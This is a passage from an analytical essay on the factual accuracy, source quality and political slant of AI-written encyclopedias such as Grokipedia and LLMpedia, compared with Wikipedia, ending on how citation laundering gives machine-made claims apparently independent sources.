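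Another reason to be careful with the 1.2 per cent is that the same configuration had a false rate of 4.5 per cent and an unverifiable rate of 6.0 per cent in a separate test of 500 articles, which Saeed and Razniewski used to choose their settings. Those articles came from a much smaller run, so their subjects were probably closer to Bush and better documented. That would explain why so few claims were unverifiable, but not why the false rate was more than twice as high as at any distance in the main audit. When GPT-5-mini did more reasoning before writing, the false rate rose to 8.2 per cent, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to extra speculative detail. GPT-5-mini's false rate is probably low on subjects like these, but the audit doesn't establish it to within a percentage point.

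### Whether "unverifiable" means unknown or invented

The share of false claims in GPT-5-mini's articles could be anywhere from about 1 per cent, if every unsettled claim in the random sample is true, to nearly a third, if every one is false. Where it falls in that range matters far more than whether the measured false rate is 1 per cent or 4.

Some unsettled claims are true. In their guide to the LLMpedia site, Saeed and Razniewski show the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of its claims and left six unsettled, but other web pages supported five of those six. Saeed and Razniewski picked this one example for a demonstration. Across the random sample, web pages did not settle more claims than Wikipedia did. The 779 subjects with usable web evidence had an unverifiable rate of 42.8 per cent, though this was a different mix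 of subjects, many of them with no Wikipedia article.

The unsettled claims are probably less accurate than the settled ones, of which the judge found about 98 per cent to be true. Facts that Wikipedia mentions have probably appeared many times in a model's training data, while the unsettled claims tend to involve rarer details, which models reproduce less reliably.

Invented details are also unusually hard to refute. Grokipedia's entry on the journalism professor Bill Adair credited him with an award from Manhattan College that he never won. Adair could refute the claim because he knows his own career, but web pages don't normally list the awards a person hasn't won, so an audit of this kind would most likely classify the claim as unverifiable. A low rate of claims marked false is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely makes things up.

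Saeed and Razniewski have become more cautious about the unsettled claims. Their original paper treats these claims mainly as knowledge that the evidence didn't cover. The later guide describes them as either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination, and acknowledges that the evidence is not enough to determine which. Finding out would require properly researching a random sample of these claims, in archives and by contacting the people concerned. Neither paper includes such a study.

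### The comparison with Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski also ran the audit on the 1,000 pairs of GPT-5-mini and Grokipedia articles whose wording they had compared with Wikipedia's. The subjects are among the most edited on Wikipedia. The Grokipedia entries date from late February 2026, about three weeks before the March rewrite.

| | GPT-5-mini, from memory | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
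| False, against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable, against Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True, against other web pages | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False, against other web pages | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable, against other web pages | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Mean length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Chance probably doesn't explain most of these gaps, and bias in the test is a more serious worry. Based on the published standard deviations, and treating the articles as independent, the differences in false rate are at least four times their standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. The gap in true rate against Wikipedia is about five times its standard error. Against other web pages, the gaps in true rate and unverifiable rate are only about 2 and 1.3 times their standard errors, so either could plausibly be due to chance.

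The two researchers designed the comparison and also built one of the systems in it. Their materials are public, so anyone who suspects them of favouring their own system can rerun the comparison. But the model used as the judge and the model that wrote LLMpedia's articles both came from OpenAI, and a judge may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own.

A single human annotator checked 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other web pages. For the Wikipedia verdicts, the annotator agreed with 87.9 per cent of the "supported" labels, 81.8 per cent of the "refuted" labels and 93.9 per cent of the "insufficient" labels. All the claims came from LLMpedia, so the check can't show whether the judge handled Grokipedia's longer and denser prose equally well.

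The published figures from this check do not add up. Agreement with 81.8 per cent of 33 refuted labels means that the annotator upheld 27 of them, yet the paper gives the annotator's total of refuted claims as 24. It also reports 93.3 per cent agreement on ten supported labels from the web sample, which is impossible with only ten labels. These may be errors in the write-up, but the check provides only limited evidence until they are resolved.

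Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancelled out. The mistakes did largely cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of each label. In the random sample, however, the judge labelled about 68 per cent of claims supported and only 1.2 per cent refuted. If one in 33 of those supported claims was really false, the share of false claims would rise from 1.2 to about 3.3 per cent.

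A second annotator would help, though perhaps less than expected. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check long AI-written research reports, gave PhD-level specialists a set of claims, some with known answers, and concluded that the specialists' unassisted verification was unreliable.

Article length also complicates the comparison, because the judge extracts at most ten claims from an article, however long it is. That works out at one claim per 200 words of GPT-5-mini's articles and one per 740 words of Grokipedia's. Longer articles can include details that the evidence doesn't cover, which may explain some of Grokipedia's extra unverifiable claims. But a rate per claim understates how many errors a reader of a long article will meet. If both sets of articles contain the same number of claims per word, the average Grokipedia entry has about eight times as many false claims as the GPT-5-mini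 article on the same subject, and over three times as many true ones.

Using Wikipedia as evidence also rewards copying it. The launch version of Grokipedia repeated Wikipedia's garbled "Commissioned on 1996" for an Indian power station, and a judge that relied on Wikipedia would have marked that date as supported. If Grok had corrected a wrong date, the same judge would have marked the correction as refuted. The web evidence avoids this problem because Saeed and Razniewski excluded Wikipedia from it. With the web evidence, the gap in true rate shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9, but Grokipedia's false rate is still more than double.

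Grokipedia probably made a higher proportion of false claims than a small model writing from memory, at least on famous subjects in February 2026. That is a poor result for a system that could consult the web. The comparison can't support a precise ranking, and it leaves out obscure subjects, about which a model has the least information.

### What people found by hand

In November 2025, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed entries from Grokipedia's launch version. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, reported that new material often had no citation, had a citation that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Grok had also removed context from some articles. The entry on "Monday" matched Wikipedia's by 96 per cent in a plagiarism checker, but had none of the Wikipedia article's 22 references. The entry on "culminating point", a term from military theory,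 cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book.

Grok added to the entry on the Canadian singer Feist that her father died in May 2021, and cited a list of indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017. An article from 2017 cannot support a claim about a death in 2021. The claim may still be true, since Tuquero established only that the father was alive when the list came out. A reader who follows the link can see that the source doesn't support the claim, but can't tell whether the claim is true.

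PolitiFact did not publish an error rate, and its reviewers looked for problems instead of sampling at random. It also wrongly reported that Grokipedia had made an error about the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony, and withdrew that claim three weeks after publication.

A year after the launch, Adair, who founded PolitiFact, went through the entry about himself and counted 32 errors in 5,600 words. The entry, labeled "fact-checked by Grok", explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gave his academic title four times. Only seven of the errors were fabrications, such as a Manhattan College award and a claim that PolitiFact began by checking a mayoral race in Tampa.

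His count is hard to reconcile with the claim-level audit. At the audit's false rate of 1.8 per cent, 32 false claims would require about 1,800 claims, or one for every three words of the entry. Adair's entry is probably worse than those on the subjects of Wikipedia's most-edited articles, because much less has been written about him. The audit probably also misses errors that a well-informed reader would catch, and Adair is especially well placed to catch errors about his own life. He may also have counted faults that the automated judge would have accepted. His count covers only one entry, which he found bad enough to write about, so it may not be typical.

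In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, published in January, Savage (2026) reported that the basic facts in his entry were accurate and seemed to come from Wikipedia, his own website and his page at the *New York Times*. But in the criticism of his work, Grok cited articles that did not exist and described episodes that never happened. An audit of ten claims, mostly about his education and career, could have given the entry an excellent score.

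The digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield, who is not fond of Grokipedia, argues that people should stop assuming every AI error is a hallucination. Adair's count supports this, since 25 of the 32 errors were not hallucinations. Better retrieval may prevent a hallucination such as an invented award, but it won't help if the model misreads the page it retrieves or if the page is about somebody else.

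### Two people in one entry

Adair's other Grokipedia entry, which gave him a career in minor league baseball, had so many errors that he gave up counting. It combined the lives of two men named Bill Adair, and most of its details were presumably true of one or the other.

Saeed and Razniewski found similar errors in the Grokipedia pages from February 2026. One entry merged a politician with a basketball player, and another combined three people named Martin Schmidt. Adair's example dates from November, so the problem continued after both the March rewrite and the September restart.

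Claim-level audits are bad at catching such mergers. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of two men named Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other a figure in American football. A paragraph that mixes their lives can get a FActScore of 100 per cent, because every sentence matches one man's Wikipedia article or the other's. The paper tested chat models of the time on 500 shared names and found that the models tended to mix up the people with the same name in a way an uninformed reader could not detect.

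Its remedy, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits the group and checks every fact against that person only. If the Hanley paragraph best fits the swimmer, the facts about football fail the check.

LLMpedia's audit fetches evidence for one name at a time, so it would probably not give the merged Adair entry a perfect score, but it might still miss the error. If the program fetched the baseball player's Wikipedia article, which doesn't mention PolitiFact or Duke University, the judge would label the claims about them "insufficient". The audit could then rate half of the entry true, half unverifiable and none of it false.

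Genes, like people, can share names. Many genes have several names, and one gene's nickname may be another's official symbol. *Affinage* (2026), which describes a collection of machine-written summaries of gene research, uses fixed rules to look for text about the wrong gene. One rule flags a summary if its dominant name is an alias that officially belongs to a different gene. The rules don't use a language model, so they can't repeat a model's mistake, but they catch only gross errors and don't measure whether a summary is correct. They also depend on an official register of gene names, and there is no equivalent register for people who share a name, such as Martin Schmidt.

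### Where machine-written articles did better

The best evidence for machine-written reference works comes from WikiCrow, FutureHouse's system for writing about human genes. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, had it write 240 articles on genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. They drew 375 statements from the two sets, shuffled them and gave them to experts who did not know which set each came from. The experts judged whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it.

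In WikiCrow, 13.5 per cent of statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9 per cent in Wikipedia. Another 3.5 per cent of WikiCrow's statements had no citation, compared with 13.6 per cent of Wikipedia's. Among statements with citations, the sources supported 86.1 per cent of WikiCrow's and 71.2 per cent of Wikipedia's. Skarlinski and colleagues call this share precision, but it differs from precision in LLMpedia's audit because an unsupported statement lowers it even if nothing contradicts the statement.

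Some of the failed statements were probably true but had the citation in the wrong place or cited a source that was too broad. Reasoning errors, in which the text contradicted its sources or went beyond them, affected 12 of WikiCrow's statements and 26 of Wikipedia's. That difference accounted for most of WikiCrow's advantage.

FutureHouse was testing its own product, as Saeed and Razniewski were, but it had experts grade the articles blind, which is a stronger design than using a model as judge. The narrow subject is a bigger limitation. WikiCrow wrote about genes from scientific papers, and Wikipedia's gene articles may be among its less carefully sourced. The result is also from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. It shows that a language model with good sources and a well-defined task can be more accurate than volunteers, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can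 write accurately about everybody from whatever is on the open web.

Wikipedia has done well in other comparisons. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to look for errors in articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and they found about the same number in each. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that later and larger studies tended to put Wikipedia ahead of general encyclopedias. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) checked the German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs against pharmacology textbooks. The information was 99.7 per cent accurate but only 83.8 per cent complete, and only 68 per cent complete on what the body does with a drug.

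The claim-level audits described here would not detect that kind of gap, since they check only what an article contains. Grokipedia's length may be an advantage here. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events, underplayed larger ones and lacked any criticism of his work. Despite its faults, Grokipedia included details from obscure parts of the internet that Wikipedia lacked. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI in the same way, to find material and to balance articles that need it. A human editor would then decide what to keep, whereas Grok makes that decision for Grokipedia.

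No blind expert comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia appears to exist, even though WikiCrow's makers showed how to run such a comparison two years ago. Newer automated tests separate coverage from citation support, which are easy to confuse. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a test for AI research agents, gives a generated article one score for how many of the facts in the matching Wikipedia article it covers and another for how many of its statements its own references fully support. Triedman and Mantzarlis suggested rating Grokipedia's claims against their citations in a similar way, but did not do so themselves.

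## How political slant enters the entries and their sources

An encyclopedia entry can contain no false statements and still favour one side through the facts it includes, the sources it cites and the words it uses. Claim-level audits miss this because they check statements one at a time. In a machine-written encyclopedia, slant can also enter through the choice of articles to rewrite and the instructions the company gives the model. Outsiders can study all of these except the instructions, which xAI has not published, by comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia.

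### Wikipedia's own slant

Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia is awkward because Musk launched Grokipedia on the complaint that Wikipedia is biased. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) quotes a post in which he argued that Wikipedia becomes an extension of the established news media's propaganda because it accepts those media as valid sources.

There is evidence of a mild political slant in Wikipedia, though "propaganda" is a stretch. Rozado (2024), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, measured how positively or negatively Wikipedia articles use 1,628 political terms, mostly names taken from existing lists. He found that the articles tend to mention politicians and other public figures on the right in more negative terms than those on the left, a difference he called "mild to moderate". He found this for recent US presidents,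 senators, Supreme Court justices and prominent journalists, among others. The summary of his findings in RealClearInvestigations (2024) lists British members of parliament and American think tanks as exceptions. Bayer (2024) reviewed the report in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, written for the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors publish about themselves. He answered the question with "Perhaps" in his headline and credited Rozado with ample quantitative evidence.

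At least some of the difference in sentiment is probably slant. Negative sentiment isn't necessarily unfair, since an accurate article about a politician convicted of fraud will be unflattering, but accurate reporting would have to explain the difference separately for presidents, senators, judges and journalists.

Wikipedia's articles on American politics have become more neutral on average. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* describes a study of 70,000 of these articles by the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu. They found that most of the change came from newer articles that were less biased or leaned the other way, and only a little from editors' revisions. An old article can therefore keep its slant even as the average becomes more neutral.

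A Grokipedia entry to the right of Wikipedia's could therefore still be closer to neutral. Musk promised an encyclopedia with less bias, which has to be tested separately from whether its entries are further to the right.

### Which articles Grok rewrote

At launch, 44 per cent of Grokipedia's entries lacked the notice crediting Wikipedia, and these differed most from Wikipedia's text. Among subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93 per cent of entries lacked it (1,914 of the 2,056 that Triedman and Mantzarlis could match). In a random sample of 30,000 articles, the notice appeared on most entries about biology, computing, sport and internet culture, but not on most biographies or most entries about history, religion, business, politics and military affairs.

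Grok also rewrote more of Wikipedia's best articles. Those with Wikipedia's top quality ratings were far more likely to lack the notice than short or unfinished ones. So although the selection looks political, xAI may have just focused on important subjects, whose articles are often both well written and contested.

In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by applying logistic regression to Grokipedia's launch version. This method estimates how each feature of an article changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. Popularity largely determined whether a Wikipedia article had a Grokipedia counterpart, with an estimated probability of 0.5 per cent for articles with few views and 83 per cent for those with the most. Among articles with a counterpart, the number of references was the best predictor of rewriting. Articles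 with recent reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, were also more likely to be rewritten. More popular articles were less likely to be rewritten once the other features were held fixed.

Disputed articles were rewritten more often, even after allowing for their popularity and references. Hadad and colleagues counted an entry as rewritten if it had no Wikipedia notice, which is a rough measure because some entries without the notice contain copied passages and Grok edited some of the entries that have it. A rewritten entry also isn't necessarily slanted. But the rewriting was concentrated on subjects where a change of wording or source is most likely to matter politically.

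### How reliable the sources are

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the citations in 883,858 launch entries with those in the matching Wikipedia articles. They used Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 frequently discussed websites, in which "blacklisted" is the worst category.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
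| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for entries without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

On controversial topics, 21.7 per cent of Grokipedia's entries cited a blacklisted site. DiResta quotes a figure of 2.0 per cent for Wikipedia.

The ninefold rise in articles with a blacklisted source overstates the problem, partly because Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations in total. More citations give an article more chances to include a bad one, which alone would roughly double the figure. The share of citations going to blacklisted sites also rose, by a factor of 3.75 before rounding, and the two changes together account for most of the ninefold rise. Blacklisted sites still received only about one citation in a thousand.

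The comparison also favours Wikipedia because it uses the site ratings of Wikipedia's own editors, who discourage one another from citing the sites they rate badly. Critics on the right consider these ratings biased. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* argues that Wikipedia's editors rate almost all American conservative outlets as unreliable, but give the Chinese state's *China Daily* and Xinhua the milder label "no consensus". If the critics are right, some of the sources counted as unreliable in Grokipedia are merely conservative. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, although he did this study independently of it.

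Triedman and Mantzarlis also used ratings from outside Wikipedia, scores from 0 to 1 that Hause Lin and colleagues had compiled from several sets of news ratings. Sites scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring below 0.2 received only about 0.03 per cent of Grokipedia's citations, or 12,522 links, but this was three times Wikipedia's share. Neither set of ratings covers most of the websites cited, but Grokipedia's sources rate worse than Wikipedia's in both, so the decline in quality is probably real.

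A few of the worst links attracted much of the attention. Mantzarlis reported in Indicator that Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia also has an entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that falsely links Bill and Hillary Clinton to a series of deaths. Such an entry may have good reason to link to people who spread the theory, but this one cited InfoWars without a warning about its reliability and described lists of the deaths as drawing on public records and witness accounts.

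Grokipedia's poor sources included foreign state media as well as right-wing sites. It had 2,903 links to China's *Global Times* and 778 to Iran's Press TV, both of which Wikipedia hardly cited. A model that accepts almost any website will pick up several kinds of slant, whatever its owner's politics.

### What kinds of source, and which way they lean

Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, sorted sources by kind instead of quality. They collected 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles in September 2026, when most Grokipedia entries had probably not changed since the spring. They used a language model, Gemini Flash 3.6, to place each of nearly 600,000 citations in one of eight categories.

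News made up 43.5 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9 per cent of Grokipedia's. Academic sources made up about 27 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and about 10 per cent of Grokipedia's. In articles on history and society, they averaged 36 per cent on Wikipedia and 14 per cent on Grokipedia. Almost every other type of source made up a larger share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. The share was 2.7 times as large for think tanks and other non-profit organisations, and 4.9 times as large for user-generated material such as posts and personal blogs.

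This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among the launch version's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. Much of the difference is probably due to method, because Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work cited. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Many of these books are scholarly, but classifying by website would not count them as academic.

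Gemini's labels are least certain at the boundary between categories. On a test sample, a second model agreed with 82 per cent of them, and where the two models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30 per cent of the time. More importantly, Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn that the kind of source doesn't establish its quality or politics. A think tank may be careful or careless and lean left or right. But such organisations often publish to influence policy, so relying on them more is another way slant can enter the entries.

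Yasseri and Mohammadi did measure the political direction. They took a public data set that gives news outlets a score from left to right, averaged the scores of the outlets cited in each article, and computed:

bias shift = average score in Grokipedia − average score in Wikipedia

Suppose outlets are scored from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), and a Wikipedia article cites two that score −0.4 and −0.2, for an average of −0.3. If Grok keeps both and adds an outlet scoring +0.3, the average moves 0.2 to the right, to −0.1, which is still left of centre.

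The actual results resemble this example. In 17,790 pairs from November 2025, entries that stayed close to Wikipedia's text showed almost no shift. Among the entries that differed most, sources tended to shift to the right, mainly in history, religion, literature and art. Even there, the most-cited news sources remained mostly left-leaning. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), which announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported that 66 per cent of articles were extensively rewritten. It described the overall leaning of the two encyclopedias as similar.

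Yasseri and Mohammadi suggest that a shift concentrated in contested subjects might reflect a deliberate decision by Grokipedia's creators, but acknowledge that they cannot test this without the prompts. Grok may instead have rewritten contested articles more heavily, needed more sources for them, and found a wider range of outlets on the open web. Some entries may even be more balanced than Wikipedia's on this measure. That would support Musk's case if the outlets were equally accurate, but a left–right score doesn't measure accuracy.

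### How the entries frame people and events

Two entries can cite the same source and still describe an event differently. When Grokipedia launched, Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States began with the partisan newspapers of the eighteenth century. Grokipedia's article presented one side's position as a definition, describing the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of the major news outlets. Its entry on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, featured criticism of his record on child sexual exploitation cases when he was the country's chief prosecutor. Musk had made the same accusation. Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found both examples, note that they looked at too few entries to generalise.

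Hadad and colleagues measured framing in 374 launch entries on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They used only the introductions because many readers stop there. A language model labelled each sentence for praise and for emphasis on conflict, and each entry's scores were the shares of its sentences with each label. The two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated, from 0.41 to 0.65 depending on the topic and label, where 1 would mean both ranked the subjects in the same order.

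Grokipedia's largest departures from Wikipedia were mostly in American politics. Its introductions had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Marjorie Taylor Greene, the strategist Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Its entries on Alex Jones, who runs InfoWars, and the activist Laura Loomer also had more praise. In a separate analysis of who supports or opposes whom in the articles, more than three-quarters of the people and organisations had nearly the same position in both encyclopedias. The slant was therefore strong in some prominent entries and weak or absent in most others.

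### Politicians in the United States

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on American politicians. Koch and Posztos compared biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026, then collected them again in November along with 452 more.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia both record that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 that banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos ran both sentences through a classifier, a program trained to label political text. It estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives as almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

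They did the same for every sentence in each biography and defined:

lean = average probability that the author supports conservatives − average probability that the author supports liberals

In February, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans but only 53 per cent of Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats. The March rewrite of the site made almost no difference. The same politicians had average shifts of 0.125 and 0.000 in November, so the pattern does not depend on one version of the text.

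Koch and Posztos then compared the shift with each politician's voting record in Congress, which political scientists summarise as a score from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The 1,022 politicians with a score fitted this line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The entry for a conservative with a score of 0.5 would shift 0.18 to the right. For a liberal with a score of −0.3, the two terms cancel, which helps explain why the average Democrat's entry hardly moves. The entry for a more liberal politician, at −0.6, would shift 0.07 to the left. Grokipedia's lean therefore rises about twice as steeply with a politician's ideology as Wikipedia's does.

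Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The stretching is clear, but their fitted line also includes a constant shift of 0.067 to the right, so the effect isn't symmetrical. They found no sign that Musk's political donations mattered. The average shift was 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money. With so few politicians, that difference could easily be due to chance, and a modest extra bias could also have gone undetected.

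Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. A language model that draws on campaign websites and friendly coverage could do this without being instructed to favour the right. This explanation fits evidence from other countries less well.

### Politicians in other countries

Vlahos and colleagues, at Ghent University, studied 1,394 people from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. They collected the articles on 26 March 2026, twelve days after the apparent rewrite. Four language models rated every article on a five-point scale from −2, strongly biased against its subject, to +2, strongly biased in favour. On average, the models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's as biased, but these averages conceal large differences:

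| Model | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |

A different choice of models could have produced a very different headline figure. The ranking depends less on that choice, since all four models rated Grokipedia less neutral. Grok, which is made by the same company as Grokipedia, showed the smallest gap, at 4.4 percentage points.

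To find the direction of the bias, Vlahos and colleagues gave each politician political scientists' scores for their party on nine issues, then estimated how ratings changed with each score while holding the others fixed. On Grokipedia, ratings were 0.221 points more favourable when a politician's party was one standard deviation further to the economic right, and 0.095 points less favourable when it was one standard deviation more supportive of equality for gay and transgender people. On Wikipedia, economic position made no clear difference, but ratings were 0.077 points more favourable with the same increase in support for equality. Support for immigration had a similar but smaller effect.

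These movements are small on a five-point scale, but they give some support to both sides of the argument, because the models detected a socially liberal slant in Wikipedia and a larger, economically right-wing one in Grokipedia. If Grok wrote in the voice of each politician's supporters, it should also have treated socially liberal politicians favourably. Koch and Posztos studied only Americans and used a different measure, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but that explanation remains unproven.

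### What model judges cannot settle

Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia does not rule out biased judges, although Vlahos and colleagues argue that it shows the slant is in the articles. All four models probably trained on much of the same web text, including Wikipedia, and may have learned to treat Wikipedia's style as the standard for neutral writing. If so, they would share a bias that their agreement would not reveal.

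The instructions to the judges included a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. Vlahos and colleagues removed it in a test on 100 pairs of articles, and 86 per cent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The definition therefore had little influence, but the test can't show what the models had already learned in training.

The ratings also don't distinguish an unfair article from an accurate one about a person with a bad record. Koch and Posztos acknowledge a similar problem with their classifier, which may score a description of a politician's views as if the writer shared them. That would explain why an article's measured lean rises with the politician's ideology even on Wikipedia. It could also explain part of the steeper rise on Grokipedia, if its longer entries spend more words on policy positions. But the rise was still steeper on Grokipedia among the pairs of articles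 closest in length, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

Human readers from different parties could rate a sample of the same articles without knowing where each came from. Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings, and Koch and Posztos say that only sentence-by-sentence annotation can separate describing a view from endorsing it. Even then, readers may disagree about how much space a scandal deserves. There is good evidence that Grokipedia's political entries differ from Wikipedia's in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence of how far either is from neutral.

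### What an instruction can do

xAI has not published its prompts, so the best evidence on the effect of instructions comes from Saeed and Razniewski, who made LLMpedia. They had three models write about the same topics under three personas: a neutral scientist, a left-leaning writer and a conservative one. The persona applied at every stage, so it could affect the outline and the choice of further subjects as well as the prose. The main topics were the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and, as a less political comparison, ancient Babylon. The experiment produced about 27,000 articles.

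A program then counted words from lists associated with different viewpoints. In every 1,000 words on Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning persona used 5.6 more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" than the conservative one, which used 2.3 more words about development. On civil rights, the left-leaning persona gave more attention to grassroots organisers and the conservative one to established institutions. For Babylon, the differences on contested political themes were not statistically significant.

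Saeed and Razniewski made 648 such comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about 32 would look significant by chance. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.00008. Thirty-seven differences met this threshold. In two further topics with little political content, quantum physics and the Japanese comic *One Piece*, only six did.

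Precision, the share of settled claims that the evidence supported, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas for the same model and topic. Saeed and Razniewski call it unchanged, but that slightly understates the difference. A fall from 98 to 94.4 per cent, for example, would almost triple the share of settled claims that were wrong. Still, there was no sign that a political persona made a model write mostly falsehoods.

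A slanted encyclopedia can therefore pass a factual audit. Suppose a governor cut taxes, opened a hospital, paid a fine for breaking campaign finance rules and lost a lawsuit over conditions in a prison. An entry that reported only the tax cut and the hospital would have a true rate of 100 per cent, and so would one that reported only the fine and the lawsuit. The phrase that changed the classifier's result for DeWine would also pass, because he has long opposed abortion. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure balance or omission.

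The persona experiment shows that a short instruction is enough to slant an encyclopedia, but not that xAI gave one. Grok's training, the sources it retrieved or an instruction to challenge Wikipedia could each produce a similar result, and people outside the company cannot tell these causes apart.

### Ruwiki, where the instruction is public

The founder of Ruwiki, the pro-government copy of the Russian Wikipedia, said its content would conform to Russian law. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals, using data from May to September 2023. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 per cent of them, but those articles drew 14.2 per cent of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. The editors had changed 77.5 per cent of the articles connected with both Ukraine and Russia.

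About 44 per cent of the changes the study classified concerned territory, sanctions or the vocabulary of the war. Editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" and removed words such as "invasion". They added links to the sites of the Russian government and the administrations of occupied areas, and deleted links to Ukrainian government sites. They worked mostly during office hours, which suggests that some were paid.

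Ruwiki's editors changed about 34,000 articles in this period. Grokipedia launched with 385,000 model-written entries that had no Wikipedia notice, more than eleven times as many.

A factual audit would catch some of Ruwiki's changes, depending on the evidence it used. A judge relying on Ukrainian documents would mark the statement that Donetsk is in Russia as refuted, while one relying on the Russian government sites that Ruwiki cites would mark it as supported. If an editor has only deleted the word "invasion", the judge has no claim to check.

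## How a machine-written claim gains sources that look independent

People usually check a doubtful claim by looking for a second source. The second source helps only if its author learned of the claim independently of the first. If the author copied it from the first, the reader has found the same evidence twice and may have no way to tell.

In citation laundering, a claim of weak or machine origin comes to look well sourced because others repeat and cite it. In circular sourcing, a work supports a claim by citing a source that took the claim from that same work. Laundering doesn't have to be circular. If a newspaper copies a false date from a blog, and a textbook copies it from the newspaper, the date has gained two respectable sources.

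### One claim in five steps

Suppose a language model writes an encyclopedia entry about a small Welsh slate quarry.

1. The model adds that the quarry closed after a flood in 1911. None of the documents it retrieved gives a reason for the closure.
2. The entry cites a county history for that sentence. The book is real and describes the quarry, but it doesn't mention a flood.
3. Someone asks an answer engine why the quarry closed. It retrieves the entry, answers that a flood closed the quarry, and links to the entry.
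4. A local journalist uses the answer in an article about the area's industrial past and credits an AI search tool, or nobody.
5. A volunteer or program working on another encyclopedia finds the newspaper article and cites it for the flood.

A reader who looks up the flood now finds a book reference, a newspaper article and two encyclopedias, although nobody in the chain has seen any record of a flood. The newspaper article probably does the most damage, because the paper's editor and reputation make the claim more credible, and the article has no link to the entry where the claim began. Before the article appeared, a patient reader could follow the links back and open the county history.

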